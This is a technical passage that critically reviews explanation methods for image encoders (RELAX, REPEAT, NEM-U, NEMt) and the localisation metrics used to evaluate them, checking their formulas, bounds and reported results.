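The same holds for any similarity that is a valid kernel, meaning it equals an inner product after some fixed transformation of the vectors. Wickstrøm and colleagues compare this with classical classifiers that score a point by its inner product with the mean of a class. In RELAX, each pixel's "class" is the set of masked pictures that show it.

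RELAX keeps only the part of each pixel's average vector that points along the original embedding. If the original direction is (1, 0), pixels with averages (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.3) both score 0.7, although showing them pulls the embedding in different directions.

If the similarity function can serve as a density over the whole embedding space, a pixel's normalised score also estimates how concentrated the embeddings of masked images showing that pixel are around the original image's embedding. Cosine similarity, which RELAX normally uses, can't serve as such a density because it doesn't change with a vector's length, so in practice the density interpretation is only an analogy.

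### How many masks are enough

Since RELAX averages over a random sample of masks, its scores contain sampling error. For similarities between 0 and 1, Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error at a pixel stays below $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues then state, in both their preprint and the journal version, that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. But their own theorem requires ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks, for $t=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$. With 3,000 masks and the same probability, it guarantees only an error below about 0.03.

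The 0.03 bound applies to one pixel at a time. A bound that holds for all 50,176 pixels in a picture of this size at once, obtained by adding up their separate failure probabilities, is about 0.05. The theorem also assumes that the encoder's embeddings contain no negative values. Without that assumption, the similarity can range from −1 to 1, and the required number of masks quadruples.

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the actual errors on ten VOC photographs and found them far below the bound. They used the average of ten runs with 10,000 masks each as the true score. They say the errors are smaller because the proof allows a similarity of zero, which masks hardly ever produce because they never hide the whole picture. That can't be the main reason, because the formula averages similarity times mask value, and this product is zero whenever the mask hides the pixel, whatever the similarity.

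A likelier reason is that the bound must cover the worst case, in which every product is 0 or 1. With interpolated masks and real similarities, many products fall in between, so they vary less. Wickstrøm and colleagues also compared an average error with a limit that must hold with high probability. For normally distributed errors, a 99% limit is about 3.2 times the average error, so even a perfect bound would have looked loose.

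In the example with one object, about 1,500 of the 3,000 masks show a given irrelevant patch, and the similarities for those masks have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the patch's normalised score is therefore 0.3/√1500, or about 0.008, compared with a contrast of 0.3. So 3,000 masks are plenty for a picture with one clear object, despite the mistaken figure, but small differences between pixels need more care.

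### The uncertainty map

RELAX also returns a second map, which Wickstrøm and colleagues call uncertainty. Its value at each pixel is the variance of the similarities over the masks that show the pixel, weighted by the mask values. They consider an explanation uncertain if the similarity varies a lot while the pixel stays visible.

This variance measures how much the similarity depends on the rest of the picture once a given pixel is visible, so it differs from sampling error. In the one-object example, an irrelevant patch has a variance of 0.09, and adding masks only estimates it more accurately. The error in the patch's score, however, shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, from 0.04 with 100 masks to 0.0008 with 300,000. A pixel can therefore have a score known to three decimal places and still look highly uncertain on the map.

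As with importance, the printed formula and the algorithm disagree, and here the disagreement matters more. The formula measures the spread around the unnormalised score, which is only about half the average similarity. It therefore counts a high similarity as a large deviation. For the one-object example the values are:

| | Object | Irrelevant patch |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, printed formula | 0.5 | 0.35 |
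| Importance, algorithm | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Uncertainty, printed formula | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Uncertainty, algorithm | 0 | 0.09 |

The printed formula makes the object more uncertain than the background, while the algorithm does the reverse. The preprint gives another definition of uncertainty, the variance of similarity times mask value. Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced this definition in the journal version, and it also makes the object more uncertain than the background (0.25 against 0.17).

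Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the one-pass algorithm with a version that computes importance first and then uncertainty, and found that the results hardly differed on 50 VOC photographs. If one version had divided by the number of masks and the other by the summed mask values, their importance scores would have differed by a factor of about two, so both programs probably used the summed mask values.

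In the one-object example, the uncertainty map adds no information to the importance map. If the similarity takes only the values 1 and 0.4, a pixel with normalised score $r$ has variance $(1-r)(r-0.4)$, so its importance determines its variance. For scores between 0.7 and 1, the variance falls as the importance rises.

### Removing uncertain pixels

U-RELAX keeps a pixel's importance if its uncertainty is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ and sets it to zero otherwise. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried setting the threshold to the picture's mean or median uncertainty, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, and chose the median with $\gamma=1$.

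With that choice, U-RELAX sets the importance scores of about half the pixels in every image to zero, however uncertain those scores are. Even irrelevant pixels would otherwise score well above zero. A pixel with importance 0.9 and slightly too much variance therefore ranks below a pixel with importance 0.6 that passes the filter.

The filter works best when one region is enough to determine the embedding, because that region then has both high importance and low variance. It can fail when two regions matter only together. Suppose a photograph shows a rider on a horse, and the similarity is 1 if both are visible and 0.4 otherwise. A pixel on the rider has importance 0.7 and variance 0.09, since the horse is visible half the time. A pixel in the background has importance 0.55 and variance 0.0675. The rider and horse are therefore the most uncertain regions, even though the embedding depends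 on them, and U-RELAX erases both if the background fills more than half the picture.

On real photographs, the filter raised a faithfulness score for two of three encoders, lowered it for the third, and slightly worsened the fit to the annotated objects. The result is very sensitive to the threshold. For SimCLR, the faithfulness score was 20.2 without the filter and 22.9 with the median threshold, but only 12.8 after lowering that threshold by 5%. Many pixels must have uncertainties within a few percent of the median, so lowering the threshold slightly erases a large part of the map.

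### REPEAT: how often a pixel counts as important

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *REPEAT* that the variance of a pixel's importance score doesn't measure how uncertain it is that the pixel is important. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score exceeds 2, and two pixels score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. The second score varies far more, but both are almost certainly above 2, so there is little doubt that both pixels are important.

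REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times, each time with new random masks. In each run it calls a pixel important if its score is at least the average score of that map. If $p$ now stands for the probability that a run calls the pixel important, the uncertainty is

$$U=p(1-p)$$

This is zero if the runs always agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they split evenly. Because the threshold is each map's own average, a pixel is "important" only relative to the rest of the same picture. Some pixels will qualify even in a picture where nothing matters much.

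Defined this way, the uncertainty is sampling error near the threshold, because the ten runs differ only in their random masks. Suppose a pixel's true normalised score is 0.005 above the average, and its similarities have the same spread as those of the irrelevant patch earlier. With 1,000 masks per run, its estimated score exceeds the average in about 65% of runs, which gives an uncertainty of 0.23. With 100,000 masks per run, it would practically always exceed the average, and the uncertainty would vanish. Wickstrøm and colleagues deliberately use fewer masks per run than in RELAX, partly because noisier runs differ more from each other.

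However, REPEAT doesn't estimate $p$ by simply counting runs. To keep a ranking among the important pixels, it gives each vote a weight, the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map:

$$\bar p_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}I_{ij}(k)\,\frac{\bar R_{ij}(k)}{\max\bar R(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of runs, and $I_{ij}(k)$ is 1 if run $k$ marks the pixel as important and 0 otherwise. REPEAT then puts this weighted average into $p(1-p)$. If all ten runs mark a pixel as important and it gets 70% of the highest score each time, then $\bar p=0.7$ and the uncertainty is 0.21, close to the maximum. More masks would not reduce it. The weighting brings back the problem that REPEAT was meant to solve, since a pixel that scores 5.6 in a map that peaks at 8 looks very uncertain even when its importance isn't in doubt.

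### The number of masks in REPEAT

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a new bound to justify using fewer masks. They embedded 1,000 VOC photographs under 1,000 masks each and report similarities between 0.5 and 0.84. Their theorem multiplies the number of masks required by the old bound by the width of this range, 0.34. They say the theorem requires 1,258 masks for an error below 0.035 with probability 0.95, but putting the same numbers into it gives about 512.

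The proof also has a gap. It uses the range of the similarity, but RELAX averages the similarity multiplied by the mask value, which is zero for a hidden pixel, so the relevant range is 0 to 0.84. With that range, the inequality behind the proof requires about 1,060 masks. Wickstrøm and colleagues settled on roughly 1,000, which comes close to the error they wanted if no similarity exceeds 0.84. They observed the similarity range with only one encoder, and similarities from another might exceed 0.84.

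### What the tests of REPEAT found

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. Both were trained on labelled images, so the results may not carry over to encoders trained without labels. The competing methods included RELAX and several gradient methods adapted through Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper.

One test replaces the encoder's weights with random ones and measures how the complexity of the maps changes. Complexity should rise, because nothing makes a random network depend on any particular region. REPEAT was the only method to pass, with a relative rise of 0.48 for ResNet50 and 0.13 for the transformer on VOC. RELAX's maps became simpler, with relative changes of −0.08 and −0.07. The test was designed for importance maps, and it is less obvious that an uncertainty map should behave the same way.

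Another test uses entropy to measure how concentrated the uncertainty is. An even map of 50,176 pixels has an entropy of ln(50,176) = 10.82, and RELAX scored the same. REPEAT scored 9.97 for ResNet50 on VOC, which is the entropy of a map spread evenly over 43% of the pixels. Much of this improvement could come from the threshold alone, because a pixel that never reaches the average gets an uncertainty of zero.

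Wickstrøm and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with satellite pictures, combined the uncertainties of each picture into one number, and tried to recognise the satellite pictures by their higher values. The AUROC is 1 if every satellite picture has a higher value than every photograph, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every satellite picture has a lower value. With VOC as the ordinary photographs, REPEAT scored 1.000 for ResNet50 and 0.973 for the transformer, while RELAX scored 0.000 for both.

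RELAX scored 0.000 even though its uncertainty separated the two kinds of picture almost perfectly, because the uncertainty was lower for the satellite pictures. Reversing the rule would have given RELAX a perfect score. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that unfamiliar pictures should have higher uncertainty. A satellite picture without a dominant object might produce a nearly flat importance map. Many pixels would then cross the average by chance, and REPEAT's uncertainty would be high. A familiar photograph of sand might have the same effect.

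The direction isn't stable for REPEAT either. When small pictures of clothing replaced the satellite pictures, REPEAT scored 0.999 for ResNet50 but 0.001 for the transformer. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect the cause is the large black borders of the clothing pictures, which the transformer could treat as unimportant with high confidence, lowering the total uncertainty.

REPEAT's uncertainty can also help detect poisoned pictures, to which an attacker has added a faint pattern that spoils training. The uncertainty detected them with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87, whether 10% or 90% of the pictures were poisoned, while REPEAT's importance scores reached only 0.56 to 0.62. A possible reason is that the masks break up the added pattern, so the affected pixels seem important in some runs and not in others.

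REPEAT's importance maps fit the annotated objects as well as RELAX's, but they react more strongly to small changes in the picture. On a measure of this sensitivity, where lower is better, REPEAT scored 0.22 and RELAX 0.01. REPEAT is also slower, because its ten runs of 1,000 masks take 10,000 passes through the encoder per picture, compared with 3,000 for RELAX.

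## Training a network to produce the masks (NEM-U)

RELAX needs thousands of masked copies of every picture because it generates its masks independently of the picture. A search by gradient descent needs fewer, but it must start again for each new picture. NEM-U avoids this search by training a mask generator, a network that outputs an explanation mask in one forward pass. The generator is trained with an objective that researchers first used on single inputs.

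### Masks optimised for one picture

Write $f$ for the encoder, $m$ for the mask and $v$ for a random fill. The masked picture mixes the original and the fill pixel by pixel, and the search looks for the mask that minimises a sum of two costs:

$$x_m=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot v,\qquad \min_m\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[d\big(f(x),f(x_m)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term of the objective is the distance $d$ between the two embeddings, averaged over draws of the fill, and the second is the size of the mask. Møller and colleagues trace this objective to a framework that MacDonald and colleagues proposed in 2019 and named after rate-distortion theory. That branch of information theory studies the trade-off between how much of a signal is kept and how badly the result is distorted. The objective is the preservation game with a random fill. Averaging over many fills keeps the mask from relying on one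 that happens to suit the encoder.

Sansone (2021), in *Leveraging Hidden Structure in Self-Supervised Learning*, fitted masks to separate parts of an embedding. His encoder turns a small photograph into eight vectors of eight numbers each, and he wanted to know whether each vector had specialised in one portion of the picture. For every picture and every vector he fits a soft mask $m_i$ by minimising the mutual information between the pictures and vector $i$, that is, how much one tells about the other. Mutual information is hard to compute, so he minimises an upper bound, which up to a constant is a squared distance:

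$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde z_i-f_i(m_i\odot x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the encoder that outputs vector $i$, and $\tilde z_i$ is a value of that vector drawn independently of the picture $x$. The distance is therefore smallest when every masked picture gives the same average vector. In effect this is a deletion game, so low mask values should mark the pixels the vector depends on.

However, the objective does not penalise the area removed, so hiding everything is a trivial solution, as Sansone points out. He never saw the search reach this solution and suspects that the problem is too nonlinear for it to do so. But if the search stops short of the optimum, the mask depends partly on when it stops, which in his experiment was after 20,000 steps. He plotted the masks for a batch of 64 pictures and found that some vectors concentrate on a recognisable portion, but he did not measure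 how often. The search produced 512 masks for this batch, and any other picture would need a new search.

### The encoder as half of a U-Net

Training a second network to explain the first was already an established idea for classifiers. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019), for example, describes a network that learns to make masks as small as possible while the classifier keeps its accuracy. NEM-U applies the idea to embeddings and uses an architecture from image segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in a picture.

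The U-Net is a common segmentation network with two halves. The first half turns the picture into smaller and smaller grids of features. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size, and at each size it also receives the features that the first half computed at that size. These shortcuts, called skip connections, let the decoder combine coarse information about what is in the picture with precise edges.

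NEM-U uses the encoder under study as the first half of its mask-producing network. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and training updates only the decoder's, which number 9 to 10.1 million depending on the encoder. A vision transformer doesn't produce progressively smaller feature grids, so Møller and colleagues reshape its internal features to fit the decoder. A final squashing function keeps every mask value between 0 and 1.

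Each training step produces a mask, multiplies the picture by it, embeds the result and adjusts the decoder to lower the loss. Adjusting the decoder requires gradients through the encoder, so NEM-U, unlike RELAX, needs access to the encoder's internals. Møller and colleagues trained for ten passes over either 2,501 VOC photographs or 10,000 COCO photographs, and tested on 1,000 others from the same dataset.

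### Why the loss needs a third term

Møller and colleagues measure distance by negative cosine similarity. Write $s$ for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the full picture and the kept part, and $\bar m$ for the average mask value. (The formula in the paper uses the sum of the mask values, but the reported sizes, from 0.06 to 0.39, are evidently averages.) With the published weights, the first two terms of the loss are

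$$-\lambda_1 s+\lambda_2\bar m,\qquad \lambda_1=1.5,\quad \lambda_2=1$$

A mask can achieve a low loss by dimming the whole picture, even though it then contains no information about which pixels matter. If the mask is 0.2 everywhere, the masked picture is the original at a fifth of its brightness. All the shapes are still there, so an encoder that tolerates changes in brightness will return nearly the same embedding, and the penalty on mask size is only 20% of what it would be for a mask of all ones.

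The third term, $B(x)$, is meant to prevent this. It uses the inverse mask, $1-m$, which shows what the mask hides. If the mask is 0.2 everywhere, its inverse is 0.8 everywhere, so the kept and discarded parts are the same picture at two brightnesses and their embeddings are nearly the same. If the mask keeps an animal and discards the background, the two embeddings should differ. Møller and colleagues therefore write that they penalise masks whose kept and discarded parts have close embeddings. They scale the penalty by $s$, because a clean split matters only once the kept part resembles the original.

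### The sign of the third term

The equations do the opposite of what the text describes. Let $t$ be the cosine similarity between the kept and discarded parts. Møller and colleagues define

$$P=-s,\qquad N=-t,\qquad B=-N\,P$$

Substituting gives $B=-(-t)(-s)=-st$. Training minimises the loss, so this term rewards a high $t$. The combined formula, $(\lambda_1-N)P+\lambda_2\bar m$, expands to the same thing, so the error is not confined to the last line. The penalty the text describes would be $+st$.

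Invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters. The last three columns give the loss without the third term, with the term as printed, and with the term as described. Lower is better.

| Mask | $s$ | $t$ | $\bar m$ | No third term | As printed ($-st$) | As described ($+st$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 everywhere | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.20 | −1.225 | −2.147 | −0.304 |
| Animal only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.100 | −1.460 | −0.740 |

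Without the third term, dimming wins narrowly. The printed term makes it win by far more, and the described term makes it lose.

The most likely explanation is a stray minus sign in the definition of $N$. If $N$ were the cosine similarity itself, $t$, both the formula for $B$ and the combined loss would match the text without any other change. The published masks also suggest a misprint, since many of them concentrate on objects, whereas a loss that rewards dimming should have produced flat masks. This evidence is not conclusive, because training may fail to find a degenerate solution that the loss favors, and Møller and colleagues stretched each mask to run from 0 to 1 before measuring its sparsity, which would hide that a mask was nearly flat. Some of their results fit the printed sign better. For SimCLR and SwAV, the discarded part alone still has an average similarity of 0.93 or more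 to the full picture. The code would settle the question, but the paper doesn't link to it.

The sign also affects what a mask means when two objects are interchangeable. In the two-bird example, suppose that keeping one bird takes up 10% of the picture and gives $s=0.95$. The other bird is in the discarded part, so $t$ is high, say 0.9. Keeping both takes up 20% and gives $s=0.97$, but leaves only background in the discarded part, with $t=0.4$. The two-term loss is lower for one bird (−1.325 against −1.255), as it should be in the preservation game. With the penalty as described, the loss is lower for both birds (−0.867 against −0.470). With the printed sign, it is lower for one bird by a wide margin. A NEM-U mask trained with the penalty as described should therefore include the second bird, which brings the mask closer to marking what is necessary as well as what is sufficient.

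### Speed and the price of training

Once trained, the generator is very fast. Møller and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 pictures with the same graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| RELAX | 2.048 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.072 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.011 |
| Simple gradient | 0.007 |
| NEM-U | 0.002 |

For a million pictures, RELAX would take almost 24 days and NEM-U about 33 minutes. NEM-U is faster than even the simple gradient because it never runs the encoder backwards after training, and its decoder is smaller than the encoders in these tests.

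These times exclude training, whose length Møller and colleagues do not report. They advise using other methods if only a few explanations are needed. A rough count suggests that NEM-U takes less computation overall than RELAX even for fairly small sets of pictures. Each training picture needs three forward passes through the encoder, for the full picture and its kept and discarded parts, and two backward passes. Ten rounds over 2,501 pictures take about 125,000 passes, as many as RELAX with 3,000 masks uses on 42 pictures. For the COCO generator, the figure is about 170 pictures. This count ignores the decoder and, more importantly, the trial runs needed to choose the loss weights. Every new encoder also needs its own generator.

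### How much the loss weights matter

Møller and colleagues chose $\lambda_1=1.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$ by looking at masks on held-out pictures and picking values that gave sparse, coherent masks for all the encoders. There may be no better way without labels, but it makes a high sparseness score partly circular as evidence for NEM-U, because they chose the weights partly for how sparse the masks looked.

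They also trained generators with nine combinations of weights for each encoder and picture set, and concluded that the method is robust to such changes. They report relevance mass, the share of a mask's total value that falls inside the boxes people drew around objects. The table gives the score at the published weights, with the lowest and highest scores from the sweep in brackets.

| Encoder | VOC | COCO |
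|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained with labels | 0.823 (0.461–0.853) | 0.697 (0.441–0.784) |
| DINO | 0.749 (0.553–0.805) | 0.688 (0.439–0.833) |
| SwAV | 0.736 (0.512–0.749) | 0.641 (0.478–0.718) |
| SimCLR | 0.710 (0.534–0.762) | 0.655 (0.507–0.703) |

"Robust" is hard to defend with these numbers. For DINO on COCO, halving $\lambda_2$ lowers the score from 0.688 to 0.439, below every competing method in the same study, including the simple gradient at 0.503. In their favour, Møller and colleagues clearly didn't choose the weights to maximise this score, since setting both to 1 would have raised it in seven of the eight cases.

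Five of the low scores on COCO fall between 0.439 and 0.443, three from DINO settings and two from settings for the encoder trained with labels. Flat masks would explain this, because a flat mask's relevance mass is the share of the picture inside the boxes, whatever the encoder. If that is what happened, training at those settings collapsed to masks with no information about location, rather than producing slightly worse ones.

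This kind of collapse is easy to produce on paper. A mask that keeps everything has $s=1$, and its discarded part is a blank picture, whose embedding might give $t=0.1$. With the penalty as described and the published weights, its loss is −0.4, well above the −0.74 for the animal mask in the earlier table. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.5, the mask that keeps everything has the lower loss, at −0.9 against −0.865 for the animal mask. A small change in the weight can therefore switch the best mask from one kind to another without passing through intermediate masks.

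The values used to fill hidden pixels also matter. When Møller and colleagues used noise instead of zeros, relevance mass on VOC fell from 0.823 to 0.503 for the supervised encoder but rose from 0.736 to 0.802 for SwAV. The supervised encoder's mask entropy rose from 9.39 to 10.76, close to the 10.82 of a perfectly even map. They conclude that neither fill has an obvious advantage, which is fair on average across the encoders. But when explaining one particular encoder, the choice could determine whether the mask shows anything.

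### Dependence on the training pictures

Unlike a RELAX map, a NEM-U mask depends on the pictures used to train the generator, and Møller and colleagues say this biases the masks. With the same SimCLR encoder, the generator trained and tested on VOC kept 21% of the picture on average, while the one trained and tested on COCO kept 6%.

Møller and colleagues suggest that the size of the COCO training set and its smaller objects may be responsible. Their COCO generators were also trained on four times as many pictures (100,000 against 25,000, counting repeats), so their masks may have shrunk more because training lasted longer. Each generator was tested only on the kind of picture it was trained on, so separating the effect of the training pictures from that of the test pictures would require running both generators on the same pictures.

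The generator may produce poor masks for pictures unlike those in its training set. If it was trained on thousands of photographs with a large animal in the middle, it may mark the middle of a new picture even when the encoder is responding to the edge. A user can check any single mask with one more pass through the encoder, by embedding the masked picture and comparing it with the original's embedding. If the similarity is low, the mask has missed something. A mask with high similarity keeps a sufficient part of the picture, but may still keep too much. Møller and colleagues also propose letting the generator improve its mask for a given input after training, which would be slower but give a better fit.

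### A set of pixels, not a ranking

The NEM-U loss depends on the embeddings of the kept and discarded parts and on the total size of the mask. It has no term for ordering the pixels within the kept part, so it gives no reason to read the mask as a ranking, the way one would read a RELAX map.

Suppose a bird's head and wing each cover 4% of a photograph. If we ignore the third term, removing one of them from the mask lowers the loss by 0.04 for size and raises it by 1.5 times the drop in similarity. A region therefore stays if removing it would lower the similarity by more than 0.04/1.5, or about 0.027. If removing the head lowers the similarity by 0.3 and removing the wing lowers it by 0.05, both stay with a mask value of 1, so the mask doesn't show that the head matters six times as much.

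Mask values between 0 and 1 don't rank pixels by importance. A value of 0.6 means that the generator shows the pixel at 60% brightness, either because that was the best compromise during training or because of uncertainty in its output. The third term, if it works as described, pushes such values towards 0 or 1 anyway. Møller and colleagues therefore advise reading a mask as an unordered set. They cite earlier work by Kolek and colleagues, who argue that sets suit pictures better than rankings do because a single pixel means little by itself. A user who needs to know whether the head or the wing matters more can hide each in turn or use RELAX.

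### Masks for a chosen label

NEM-U explains the embedding as a whole, but a doctor reading a chest radiograph that may show several diseases needs a separate mask for each. In *NEMt*, Møller, Amiri and colleagues (2025) add target labels to the loss, so the generator learns to mark the evidence for a given output of the model. They also add a smoothing operator to reduce artifacts in the masks, much as Fong and Vedaldi had to in their searches. On public collections of lung radiographs and skin pictures, they report that NEMt achieves better relevance mass and sparser masks than competing methods and runs several hundred times as fast.

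NEMt requires labels. For an encoder, the closest equivalent would be to train the generator on similarity to a chosen corpus, as in COCOA, instead of similarity to the image's own embedding. For medical classifiers, Med-CAM (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a segmentation network from scratch to mark the minimal evidence for a classifier's decision, whereas NEM-U would reuse the classifier's own layers.

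### When the shape of the mask carries the answer

A trained generator takes the whole image as input, so it can pass on information through which pixels it selects as well as through what those pixels contain. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) demonstrates this problem for methods that jointly train a selector, which picks the pixels, and a predictor, which predicts the label from them. The selector can classify the image itself and encode the label in the positions of the pixels it picks. With handwritten digits, ten positions in the black background would be enough, one per digit. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe a similar case in practice, where a single black background pixel predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

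Puli and colleagues call such explanations encoding and give the term an exact definition. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the explanation selects the set of features $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_v=a$ mean that those features have the values $a$. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

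Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and otherwise it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. Someone who knows only that $a$ is 1 should expect a label of 1 with probability 0.7, because half the time the label has nothing to do with $a$. Someone who also knows that the explanation shows $a$ can infer that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The explanation therefore depends on $c$ but never shows it. This case is less blatant than the black pixel, since the label really does depend on the coin shown. It is also harder to catch, because they prove that this explanation gets the best possible score on two common tests that check whether any information about the label remains after removing the selected features.

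NEM-U is protected against the crudest form of this. Its encoder is frozen, so the encoder and decoder cannot develop a shared code during training, and a black pixel in a set position would not reproduce the embedding of a dog. But a frozen encoder still responds to shapes. If the generator cuts a dog out of its background and leaves black around it, the masked picture has a sharp dog-shaped outline that the original may have lacked. Some of the similarity between the two embeddings could then come from the outline rather than the fur inside it. The generator could also draw fine patterns along the edges that push the embedding in the right direction, as the masks of Fong and Vedaldi did in the sky. Gradients through the encoder train the generator towards patterns that have this effect, and NEM-U's loss has no smoothness term to discourage them.

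The definition can be applied to embeddings by replacing the label with the embedding, but it then becomes very strict. The full picture determines the embedding exactly, so unless the kept pixels do too, almost any choice of pixels that depends on the rest of the picture reveals extra information about the embedding. The counterpart of $c$ in the coin example would be a background that determines which object the encoder responds to. A mask that shows the object without the background would count as encoding, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the background is irrelevant. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the similarity comes from the choice of pixels. Puli and colleagues measure the extra information as the mutual information between $E_v$ and $y$ given the values shown, which would be hard to estimate for a vector of a thousand numbers.

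A simpler control is possible with a frozen encoder. Using the mask for a photograph of a dog, a researcher can fill the kept region with flat grey or the texture of an unrelated picture, then compare the embedding of the result with that of the original photograph. The researcher can then repeat this with masks of the same size from other photographs. If the dog's own mask gives a clearly higher similarity, its shape contributes some of the similarity that the explanation attributes to the pixels. Møller and colleagues don't report such a test.

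## Checking masks against what people marked

Localisation tests compare an explanation with the objects that people marked in an image. They are easy to run because VOC and COCO already supply the annotations, and they provide much of the published evidence for RELAX and NEM-U.

### Scoring a map against a marked region

The simplest test is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) describes for classifiers. A classifier's map for "dog" scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on a dog. *There and Back Again* (2020) also counts a point within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, and averages the accuracy over the classes.

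An embedding has no classes, so there is no separate map for "dog". Wickstrøm et al. and Møller et al. therefore merge all the annotated objects in a picture into one region and compare the single map with that. Merging enlarges the target, which makes a high score easier to get, and the score can't show whether a map separates the dog from the sofa it lies on.

The pointing game uses only one pixel of the map. Two other measures use more pixels, and both papers trace one of them, relevance rank, to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). In what follows, $R$ is the annotated region, $|R|$ is its number of pixels and $m_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$.

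- Relevance rank takes the $|R|$ pixels with the highest values and gives the share of them that lies in $R$.
- Relevance mass, used earlier to compare NEM-U's loss weights, is $\sum_{i\in R}m_i\,/\,\sum_i m_i$. Negative values don't count.

Møller and colleagues add two measures of complexity, on the view that people can read a map more easily if it highlights few pixels. Entropy divides each value by the map's total to get shares $p_i$ and computes $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. It is highest for an even map. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 for an even map and approaches 1 when one pixel holds everything. With the $n$ values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

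$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2k-n-1)\,m_{(k)}}{n\sum_{k=1}^{n}m_{(k)}}$$

Here are two invented maps of 16 cells, with the four annotated cells in bold. Map A is graded, as a RELAX map would be, while map B marks half of the object and nothing else.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&\mathbf{0.9}&\mathbf{0.8}&0.6\\0.2&\mathbf{0.7}&\mathbf{0.5}&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&\mathbf{1}&\mathbf{1}&0\\0&\mathbf{0}&\mathbf{0}&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

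The four highest cells of map A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Three of them lie in the annotated region, so the relevance rank is 0.75. The cells in the region sum to 2.9 and the whole map to 5.7, so the relevance mass is 0.51. All of map B's value lies in the region, so its relevance mass is 1. Its relevance rank depends on how ties are broken, because only two cells are nonzero and the other two places in the top four go to cells tied at 0. With random tie-breaking, each of those places falls in the region with probability 2/14, and the expected rank is (2 + 2 × 2/14)/4, or 0.57.

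| Measure | Map A | Map B | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Relevance mass | 0.51 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 2.57 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| Gini index | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0 |

So a mask that leaves out half of the object gets a lower relevance rank but not a lower relevance mass. A different weakness of relevance mass is that it depends on where the map's zero lies. Subtracting 0.2 from every cell of map A raises its mass from 0.51 to 0.84, while its rank stays at 0.75. This matters for RELAX, whose scores for irrelevant pixels lie far above zero. Møller and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before they measure complexity, but they don't state whether they do so for relevance mass.

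The complexity measures ignore position, so shuffling the pixels of a map changes neither. A mask that marked only the top left pixel of every picture would have an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

### RELAX against gradient maps

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on 1,000 pictures from each set and repeated every experiment three times. The table compares RELAX with the simple gradient by percentage of hits in the pointing game.

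| Encoder | Gradient, VOC | RELAX, VOC | Gradient, COCO | RELAX, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained with labels | 82.8 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| SimCLR | 75.9 | 85.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| SwAV | 76.3 | 84.7 | 60.0 | 67.8 |

The column headings follow the journal version. The preprint has the same numbers but swaps the VOC and COCO headings, so it lists 72.6 against 67.1 under VOC. The journal is almost certainly right. Another version of the paper, with fewer experiments, gives RELAX 87.1 on VOC and 73.1 on COCO for the encoder trained with labels. COCO should also be the harder set because its objects are smaller.

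RELAX scores highest in every comparison in the table, but the gradient map is a weak baseline because it averages the gradients of all the coordinates. The choice of masks also affects the score about as much as the choice of method. When Wickstrøm and colleagues hid square patches instead of using smooth grids, the larger patches raised the COCO score of the encoder trained with labels from 72.6 to 78.9. The smallest patches lowered SimCLR's VOC score from 85.2 to 77.3, only slightly above the gradient map's 75.9.

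### NEM-U against RELAX

Møller and colleagues compared both methods on four encoders, using boxes as the annotation. Each cell shows the VOC score, then the COCO score.

| Encoder | Rank, RELAX | Rank, NEM-U | Mass, RELAX | Mass, U-RELAX | Mass, NEM-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained with labels | 0.719 / 0.689 | 0.691 / 0.644 | 0.599 / 0.556 | 0.679 / 0.628 | 0.823 / 0.697 |
| DINO | 0.761 / 0.725 | 0.738 / 0.638 | 0.642 / 0.592 | 0.726 / 0.669 | 0.749 / 0.688 |
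| SwAV | 0.721 / 0.685 | 0.686 / 0.582 | 0.589 / 0.544 | 0.662 / 0.615 | 0.736 / 0.641 |
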